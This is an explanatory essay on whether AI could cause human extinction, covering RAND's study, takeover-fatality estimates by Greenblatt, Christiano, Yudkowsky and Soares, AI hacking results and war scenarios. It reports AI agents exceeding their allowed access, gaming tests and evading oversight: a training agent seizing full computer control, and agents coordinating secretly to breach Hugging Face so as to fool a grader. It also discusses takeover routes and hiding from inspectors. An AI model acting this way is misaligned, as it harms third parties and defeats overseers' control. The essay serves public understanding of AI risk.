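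RAND's report considers three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. A government might give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI might gain control without permission. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

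The researchers were less confident about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to spare just one person in about 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The researchers did not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out.

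The survivors' prospects may be worse than their number makes them seem. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, with no working hospital and perhaps nobody who knew how to farm. RAND's researchers acknowledge that a population large enough to recover could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

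The clearest threat was climate change caused by certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's annual plastic production could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The researchers thought ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. The report calls the gases a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis, although the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

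They also considered combinations. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

From these scenarios, the team identified four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
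4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if the system lacked any of the four, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The study therefore shows that extinction would be very hard to cause, a weaker conclusion than the hypothesis the team set out to test.

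### What the study may have missed

Critics point out that the researchers considered only known dangers. A system much more capable than its human opponents might find a method the researchers had not considered, or a way around an obstacle they thought decisive. If three researchers cannot describe such a method, that is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

This objection is hard to test, because people's failure to find a method doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail too. It also applies better to some of RAND's obstacles than to others. A more capable system might well deceive inspectors who would catch a human conspirator. It would have more trouble overcoming the spread of people across every continent, which greater intelligence would not reduce.

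Critics also argue that an AI system would probably take control before killing everyone. Conquerors seldom need to kill most of a population. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered within a day of the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed around a thousand. Even including the many soldiers killed in the previous days of fighting, the dead were a tiny fraction of the population. An AI system that won in a similar way could then take decades to kill everyone, if that were its goal, and nobody would be able to stop it.

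This is the better objection, because it removes several of RAND's obstacles at once. Isolated communities would be much easier to reach if no government could protect them, and the system would no longer need to hide chemical plants from inspectors. The difficulty of killing everyone in a single attack should therefore not much reassure anyone who expects AI to win a war by other means. But the victorious system would still have to keep itself running, which at present it could not do without people.

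### Dependence on human labour

People run the power stations that supply AI systems, repair the cooling equipment and replace failed chips. RAND's researchers thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. A system that killed everyone today would soon lose power and be unable to achieve any longer-term goal.

Chips may be the hardest thing to replace. dnhkng explains in *The Silicon Leash* that every advanced chip depends on machines that only ASML makes, and ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers of its own. AI Impacts, a research group, adds that engineers learn much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI system might be able to work everything out for itself, but it could not be confident of that without testing the whole supply chain. Killing everyone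 before then would put its own future at risk.

The AI system would not need new chips immediately. If 10% of its working chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity would be more urgent because a power grid needs constant attention. A data centre with its own solar panels, however, might manage without the grid.

In the long run, the machines would have to replace themselves. Suppose everyone died and left an AI system with 1,000 robots. If every 1,000 robots could build only 900 replacements before wearing out, about 350 would be left after ten generations. If they could build 1,100, there would be about 2,600. The system would also need to replace its chips, solar panels and the tools for making them at least as fast as they wore out, since a lasting shortage of any one could stop production of the rest.

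Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She proposes it as a milestone and thinks it plausible within 5–10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she calls it more likely than not within ten years and says it seems to be a requirement for full extinction. Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer because robots and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

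Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, expects the change to be much faster once superintelligence exists. He thinks the inability to act in the physical world would hold superintelligent systems back, so they would put their resources into robotics and could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. That might be possible if the factory owners cooperated. Lee's examples are a reason for doubt, but engineers of ordinary human ability built those robots and cars. The disagreement is largely about how far greater intelligence can make up for practical experience.

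Better robots would make a takeover more dangerous. They would let an AI system survive without people, and they could reach survivors who had hidden from a pandemic or a war. Well before AI systems could survive on their own, robots would also weaken people's bargaining position, because technicians could not stop a data centre by going on strike if robots could replace them. Companies would probably build such robots anyway, because they would be profitable. For the same reason, Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful.

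AI systems' partial dependence on human labour might protect only some people. Cotra suggests asking how many humans a population of AI systems would need, and whether those humans would need expertise or could just follow instructions. If a system needed a million workers, it would have a reason to keep a million people alive, but not to spare the other eight billion or let the workers go free. Such dependence is therefore a much better safeguard against extinction than against defeat.

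An AI system's need for people might not always prevent extinction, either. The strongest warming gases would stay in the atmosphere for centuries after the system that released them had stopped working. The Sociable's list of RAND's minimum requirements for this scenario does not include operating without people, although Vermeer concludes in general that an AI system would need all four abilities. A system that cared about its own future would still have a strong reason not to release the gases, but one that wanted only to end human life might not.

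### What models could do by December 2026

AI systems have clearly gained the ability to break into computer networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt.

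It then succeeded in all 12 of its other runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test gave the models a goal but no plan for reaching it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

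Models had struggled with easier tests only months before. The institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier simulated attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version doubled that success rate. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

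These results bear on RAND's second requirement, control of key physical systems, because computers run many of those systems. But breaking into a network does not show that an attacker could keep control of it. Only some automated protection was defending Zero Energy during the attack, and the models' usual safeguards were off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, though they had no login details. The network was small and had no real users, and the models' goal was narrow.

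However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and that better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits. On tests involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the most difficult level.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, according to Help Net Security. He considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. But he does not think the result proves that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

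A takeover would require much more than Zero Energy tested. A system would have to stay hidden while people searched for it, keep access to many networks at once, and turn that access into lasting control of power stations, factories or weapons, even though their operators could disconnect the computers. Zero Energy also did not test whether a model could persuade people to help it for months or years, or whether machines could mine metals, make chips or repair a power line.

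The institute notes that developers put safeguards on their most capable models and monitor how people use them, but this barrier could weaken soon. Haigh expects models with openly downloadable weights, which lag the leading ones by four to six months, to reach similar cyber capabilities during 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could then run such a model without a developer monitoring its use.

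## Whether a takeover would end in extinction

If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power and could keep their machines running without human workers, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that everyone would die. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), puts the probability of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. They disagree mostly about whether such systems would care about people even slightly, and whether slight concern would be enough to prevent extinction.

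### Three causes of death

AI systems might kill people to win power or to keep it. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely if the systems are only a little stronger than their opponents. A far stronger system could win without mass killing, but a weaker one might greatly reduce its risk of losing by causing a pandemic. Failed attempts could also kill many people. On the other hand, mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and a system might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured by human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. The comparison is weak, though, because coup leaders generally want people to rule over and an AI system might not.

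People might instead die as a by-product of industrial expansion. AI systems with the goal of getting as much computing power or as many space probes as possible would build mines, factories and power plants very quickly. This could boil the oceans or strip the land of everything people need.

Finally, a system might kill people because it wants to. Human beings appear everywhere in a language model's training, so a model could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because a system that reflected on such preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. He defines death broadly, and would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it.

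### Why indifference could be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) assumes an AI that does not care at all about people or any other sentient life. Living things contain energy, which the AI could use to launch its space probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. If it left living things alone but surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. There is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, but the AI could take both, as long as the energy in living things was worth the effort of collecting it.

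In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to a small share of a billionaire's wealth. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. A superintelligence might have to give up very little to spare Earth, but an indifferent one would have no reason to give up even that.

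Working for a superintelligence might not be enough for people to keep their access to sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade reduces the labour that the more productive country needs to make its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other country's from 50 to 45. But this compares trading with leaving each other alone, and a conqueror can also take the other side's land. After cars arrived, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence might get more from sunlight than people could produce with it.

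Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and he thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all forever. This is the weaker part of his argument, because a system with complete control could confiscate every advanced chip. One commenter on his post also pointed out that several superintelligent guards per person would add little to the resources needed to keep people alive. A rival would be a greater threat to a system that had only just won and did not yet have complete control.

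All of this assumes a system that wants ever more resources. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such a system, because an AI that escaped and lived off a small solar panel without bothering anyone would be a commercial failure, and its makers would build another. He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing setup and used it to start the program and get the answer. But o1 was persisting at a task OpenAI had set, which is very different from wanting ever more resources. Greenblatt gives a better reason to expect expansion. If several systems share power, only some of them need to want to expand, unless the others stop them or reach an agreement with them.

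Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether the systems would have such a motive. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They do not claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save the friend.

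### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied to Soares's post that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for having people alive, or for having them dead, could decide whether it killed them.

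Greenblatt makes the same argument in more detail. The main drawback of sparing people is delay. A system could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while machines moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the system could go on to use the resources of many galaxies, he expects the delay to reduce what it eventually has by well under a billionth. As a rough check, if those resources became unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

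Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than building shelters, but Greenblatt still thinks it would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and notes that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

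A system would give up much more by sparing people if killing them would help it to win. Suppose that sparing half the population would lower its chance of victory from 99% to 98%. It would then lose, on average, 1% of what it would gain by winning, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Slight concern for people would therefore do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself.

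An AI system's slight concern for people could also fail to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives three reasons, the first of which is that the system might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose nearly 1% of the total value by waiting a month. But an impatient system would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from people.

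The second is competition. Suppose two AI systems each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters for humans, its rival ends up twice as large. The delay would make almost no difference to the AI systems as a group, but the one that paused could lose a war because of it. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares does not particularly expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the main danger Christiano sees at this stage disappears, and the case for extinction depends more on indifference.

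The third is neglect. People and organisations are bad at carrying out minor intentions unrelated to their main work, even when these would take little effort. An AI might slightly prefer that people live but never act on that preference.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative, so the numbers are guesses. They are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter most.

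He gives an 85% probability that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% probability that such a motive would not be enough. The probability that the motive exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance of much stronger concern, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%. Some systems may also not want to expand quickly. This leaves a probability of about 25% that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including 15% that it kills everyone.

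He then adds the other two causes.

| Cause of death | Probability that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die, and some smaller losses |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | About 25% of people on average, counting the cases where everyone dies |
| A wish to kill | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |

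If the three causes are independent, the probability that none of them kills everyone is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. That makes the probability of extinction 22%, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%,

or about half. He does not show how he arrives at the 35%, but it roughly fits his other figures. Leaving out the cases where everyone dies, expansion would kill about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. Allowing for people who would have died from either cause, and adding a little for the wish to kill, gives about 35%.

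The average death toll from a takeover could be 50% of humanity even if few takeovers would kill close to half. Some critics think outcomes in the middle are especially unlikely. They argue that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI systems would then either lose or have a reason to kill them all. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, little would protect the survivors. If nearly every takeover killed either almost nobody or everybody, an average of 50% would imply a probability of extinction of nearly 50%, about twice Greenblatt's figure.

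The result depends most on the 85% probability that the motive exists. One reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes put this at no more than 10–15%. If we use 15% and keep the 15% chance that concern is not enough, the probability that the motive exists and suffices falls to about 13%. Expansion would then kill a large share of humanity about 87% of the time. If the same proportion of those cases ended in extinction as in Greenblatt's estimate (15 out of 25), the probability of extinction from expansion alone would be about 52%. The true figure would probably be higher, since a system with no concern at all would have no reason to leave survivors.

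### How the estimates changed

Christiano's estimates have changed less than they seem to have. Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* that Christiano told a podcast there was something like a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most people dead. This is much lower than 50%, but it accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. Christiano later published fuller estimates, with a 22% probability of takeover and an 11% probability that most people die because of one. Dividing the second by the first again gives a 50% chance that most people die if a takeover happens. He warned readers not to take even these figures too literally, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

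Greenblatt changed his mind more. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if so, it would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. In his 2025 notes, which he wrote partly because someone else's estimate seemed much too low, he put extinction at about 25%. These changes came from reconsidering the arguments, since nobody has observed an AI takeover.

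### What slight concern would have to be like

A system that cares slightly about people might not give up even a small share of its resources for them. A billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If the system valued humanity's survival only as much as one extra star, it would take the galaxy, and having more resources would not change that choice. Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large that fraction is in absolute terms. Most people would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet in exchange for another galaxy. He concedes that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have this kind of care. His 85% therefore depends on the system's motives having a fairly specific structure, unless someone else gives it a reason to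 spare people.

Christiano thinks AI systems are quite likely to care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, because humans, the one intelligent species we know, do. He argues that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of such creatures, although evolution was not directed towards this. Developers train AI systems on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for seeming kind. If a system ends up with a messy mixture of preferences, he sees little reason to be confident that less than a trillionth of them would favour leaving people alone.

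Soares doubts that people are kind in the way this argument needs. If humans met a young alien species, he thinks, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky argue that even people who want to preserve nature might, given the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people until it liked them better.

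Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of how an AI's concern for people could go wrong. An AI might grant everybody's wishes until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. These examples give good reason to doubt that slight concern would produce a wonderful future, but weaker reason to expect extinction, because several of them leave people alive. Christiano points out that someone trying to help people will usually try something else after seeing that they dread the help. It is also much easier to avoid murdering people than to give them everything they would want on reflection.

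The evidence from today's language models is mixed. When a commenter asked Soares about models that already seem to care, he answered that predicting what a caring person would say is little evidence of caring. Anthropic has since found that training on ethical advice can improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, which is somewhat better evidence of caring. But a system whose training had given it a strong and reliable concern for people would probably not take over, so the systems that did would mostly be ones whose training went wrong. A well-behaved chatbot may be a poor guide to how they would act.

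### Trade with other civilisations

Much of Greenblatt's case relies on an AI sparing people as part of a trade with someone else who cares about them. When a reader asked him to divide up his confidence that an AI would have a reason to spare humanity, he guessed that perhaps 60% came from trade and 40% from the AI's own kindness.

The simplest kind of trade is with aliens. An AI that spread through space might meet other civilisations, and some of them might trade for living humans or treat the AI better for having spared humanity. The AI could keep people alive for this reason.

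A stranger version, called acausal trade, involves civilisations that never make contact. For example, two people in separate rooms might each be able to do the other a favour with little effort. They cannot communicate, but each can predict the other very well, and each will do the favour only for someone who would do the same. Both may then do it. Supporters think a superintelligence might spare people on Earth because distant civilisations that care whether such people survive would do something it wants in return.

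Christiano mentions a version that uses simulations. A powerful civilisation could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not rule out being in such a test. Suppose sparing people would use a billionth of its resources, and it saw a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth 1% of them. The expected reward would be one part in a hundred million, ten times the amount used. *Message to Any Future AI*, published online for future AI systems to read, is based on a similar hope. It tries to persuade even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips that preserving human lives is in its own interest.

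These arguments have several weak points. The buyers would have to want these particular humans, and might be just as happy with a trillion other contented beings. They might also have better uses for their resources, although Greenblatt notes that a tiny fraction of civilisations could be enough. The AI would have to accept the reasoning before it had killed everyone. Soares says that one form of the argument has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Buyers might also accept stored brain scans, in which case the AI would not need to keep anyone alive.

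The calculation about simulations would also work for a civilisation that rewarded cruelty. If an AI saw the same one-in-a-million chance of a reward for killing people, the two incentives would cancel out. Greenblatt himself mentions that someone might threaten to harm people to get something from those who care about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death. We have no evidence about which of these possibilities a superintelligence would take seriously.

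### Life after a takeover

Survivors might live fairly ordinary lives under rulers they could never remove. But Greenblatt notes that a system with only slight concern for humans might still boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It would have enough energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food would take far more.

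Other possible futures are hard to classify as survival or death. Greenblatt does not count it as death if an AI scans people's brains and runs them as software, provided they agree or would be content with it on reflection. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store people's brains as data and sell them to aliens, and he does not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo. But he would still call most such futures death, since they begin with everyone's body being destroyed. Consent might also mean little if the only alternatives were living in a shelter or dying. Part of the gap between the estimates of 25% and near-certainty therefore comes from different definitions of death.

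Even the best of these futures would be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence. Greenblatt expects the long-run future to be much worse after a takeover whether or not people survive, and says that changing the probability of extinction from 90% to 10% probably shouldn't change what anyone does about the risk. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity ending up in a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy, because humanity could have filled the stars with life.

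The probability of extinction still matters for what researchers tell the public. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that calling death nearly certain if it is not would mislead people, just as climate activists would mislead them by claiming that one missed emissions target will kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge, saying that his post explained only why an indifferent AI would kill people and that he had argued elsewhere that AI would be indifferent.

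## Destruction by accident, war and misuse

AI could also contribute to mass death without any system trying to take power. A system might do great damage while carrying out an ordinary task, governments might let machines escalate a war, or a terrorist might get expert help from an AI. These routes are easier to picture than a takeover because accidents, wars and terrorism already happen, though it is harder to see how any of them would kill everyone.

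### How a fault becomes a disaster

Some accidents begin with a badly specified task. During training, one of OpenAI's agents was told to publish a post showing an exact time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. According to OpenAI's technical report on a later incident, the agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more power over the computer than it needed, gave itself full control and changed the time. The training process then rewarded it. Like almost all instructions, the agent's described the desired result without listing everything it should leave alone.

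Other accidents begin when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) gives the example of a military model whose predictions are distorted because its training data over-represents certain regions or kinds of conflict. Such a model might be right thousands of times in familiar conditions, so its users could have good reason to trust it before it fails in unfamiliar ones.

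Most faults of either kind would do only local damage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain of events that would have to follow before a fault threatened humanity. In simplified form, it has four links:

1. **Trigger.** The faulty system can affect something important, and any check between its decision and the action misses the fault.
2. **Spread.** The damage passes to other systems before anyone can isolate them, or many systems have the same fault.
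3. **Failed intervention.** People notice too late, disagree about what to do, or cannot switch the system off because hospitals or power grids depend on it.
4. **Failed recovery.** The survivors lack the supplies, knowledge or cooperation they would need to rebuild.

Widespread use of the same model could make the second link much more likely. Suppose ten countries run their power grids with ten different control systems, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10^20. If all ten use the same model, and some unusual input makes every copy fail, the chance could be as high as 1%. Companies and governments could end up in this position because they all want the best model.

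Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each link needs its own evidence. A serious incident shows that a trigger is possible, but not that the damage would spread worldwide or that people would fail to recover.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into programs, each through one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

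No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. Agents that got such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in less than a week.

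The agents soon worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. Some hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. They got past OpenAI's controls, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined in. There was no such grader, and OpenAI was not checking the records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

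Both kinds of fault helped trigger the attack. Some tasks were impossible, and the message board was unlike the official tool through which OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they wanted to help the group cheat. The attack was therefore an accident from OpenAI's point of view, but the agents acted deliberately. They also collected passwords and access as a means to another end, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described that end as "a rather narrow testing goal".

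In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine at Hugging Face to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They also misused a few accounts at other services. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Many other organisations download those files, so a corrupted one could have spread the damage much further.

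It took weeks to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day the agents were communicating again. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised how significant the messages were. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until a week later.

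Luck also helped end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably ended those agents' runs.

The incident had a clear trigger, limited spread and a serious delay in intervention, but recovery was straightforward. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the security holes. The agents had no reason to attack a power grid, because doing so would not have helped them with the test.

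The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search a huge volume of records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI reports that its normal product instructions can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. That is reassuring about the products it sells, but developers will keep testing their most capable models with safeguards off because they need to know what those models can do.

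### Automated escalation

War is a more direct route to mass death, because the weapons already exist and are meant to kill. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of war between states, robots first make countries more self-sufficient. Trade then does less to restrain governments, and each government expects the others to treat it as expendable. Armies replace soldiers with drones and later replace the drones' human commanders with AI, because only AI can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once.

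Leaders then program red lines into the fleets, sometimes just to look tough during negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond too strongly, which crosses a more serious line and triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to reverse this escalation find it difficult, and backing down makes them look weak to their voters.

Small differences in the size of each response can determine whether a conflict grows or dies down. Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is 50% larger. The tenth response would be about 58 times the size of the first attack. If each response were 20% smaller than the attack before it, the tenth would be only about a tenth of the size of the first attack. Human commanders can also respond too strongly, but they usually have time between attacks to change the policy. Automated fleets might get through all ten responses before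 anyone had begun to reconsider it.

In Critch and Tsimerman's other war scenario, companies fight governments. Robotics companies build fleets that can mine, manufacture and defend themselves. Politicians cannot agree on how to regulate them, and employees come to trust their employers more than their countries. One company destroys some foreign spy drones and then, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. Its own government sends in the police, the company secretly launches a cyberattack on that government, and the government responds with military force. Other companies see this as a terrifying precedent, and fighting breaks out in many countries. The war ends when one company releases its lethal pathogen and tries, but fails, to trade its private vaccine for safety.

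Each decision in this story is understandable, but it depends on governments letting private companies spend years building self-sustaining armies. States have usually guarded their control of organised violence closely, and a company would need land, power and raw materials, which its government could cut off early.

In a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and colleagues at RAND considered six ways AI might start a major war and, according to RAND's summary, concluded that none was likely to do so directly. AI could give one state an advantage that tempts it to attack, or frighten a rival into attacking before it falls behind. It could make war cheaper, or cause unrest at home that leaders try to distract from with a conflict abroad. It could also take military action by accident or give leaders bad advice. The team reasoned that leaders tend to manage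 crises, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and human oversight and institutions provide further protection.

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario begins with governments removing much of that protection, so it does not quite contradict RAND's argument. That argument is strong as long as people make the important decisions and have time to make them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether both conditions will continue to hold.

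Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew the system was new, so he judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had misread sunlight on clouds. A machine with a simple rule to retaliate would have launched missiles in response. But a more capable AI system might have reasoned as Petrov did, and a more frightened officer might have believed the warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational.

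Governments have made some effort to keep people in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons as a sign that even rivals want to avoid an unintended war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* does not expect AI to cause such a war in the near future. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Global Challenges Foundation says that many small steps in military automation can together move authority from people to machines without anyone choosing that result. An agreement about nuclear launches would not prevent this in the rest of the armed forces.

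AI could also make war more likely before any machine is in command. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if a government tried to build superintelligence, its rivals might see the project as a threat to their existence and attack it. They might be more willing to attack if they could do so without nuclear weapons, because they would expect milder retaliation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think such a war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop someone else from gaining one.

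Smaller wars might also matter. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that they could draw in great powers that back opposing sides, and could serve as testing grounds for new weapons. It concludes that smaller wars would raise the risk of a great-power war, but with less confidence about how much. It leaves open what effect an arms race would have, since a race can end in stable deterrence.

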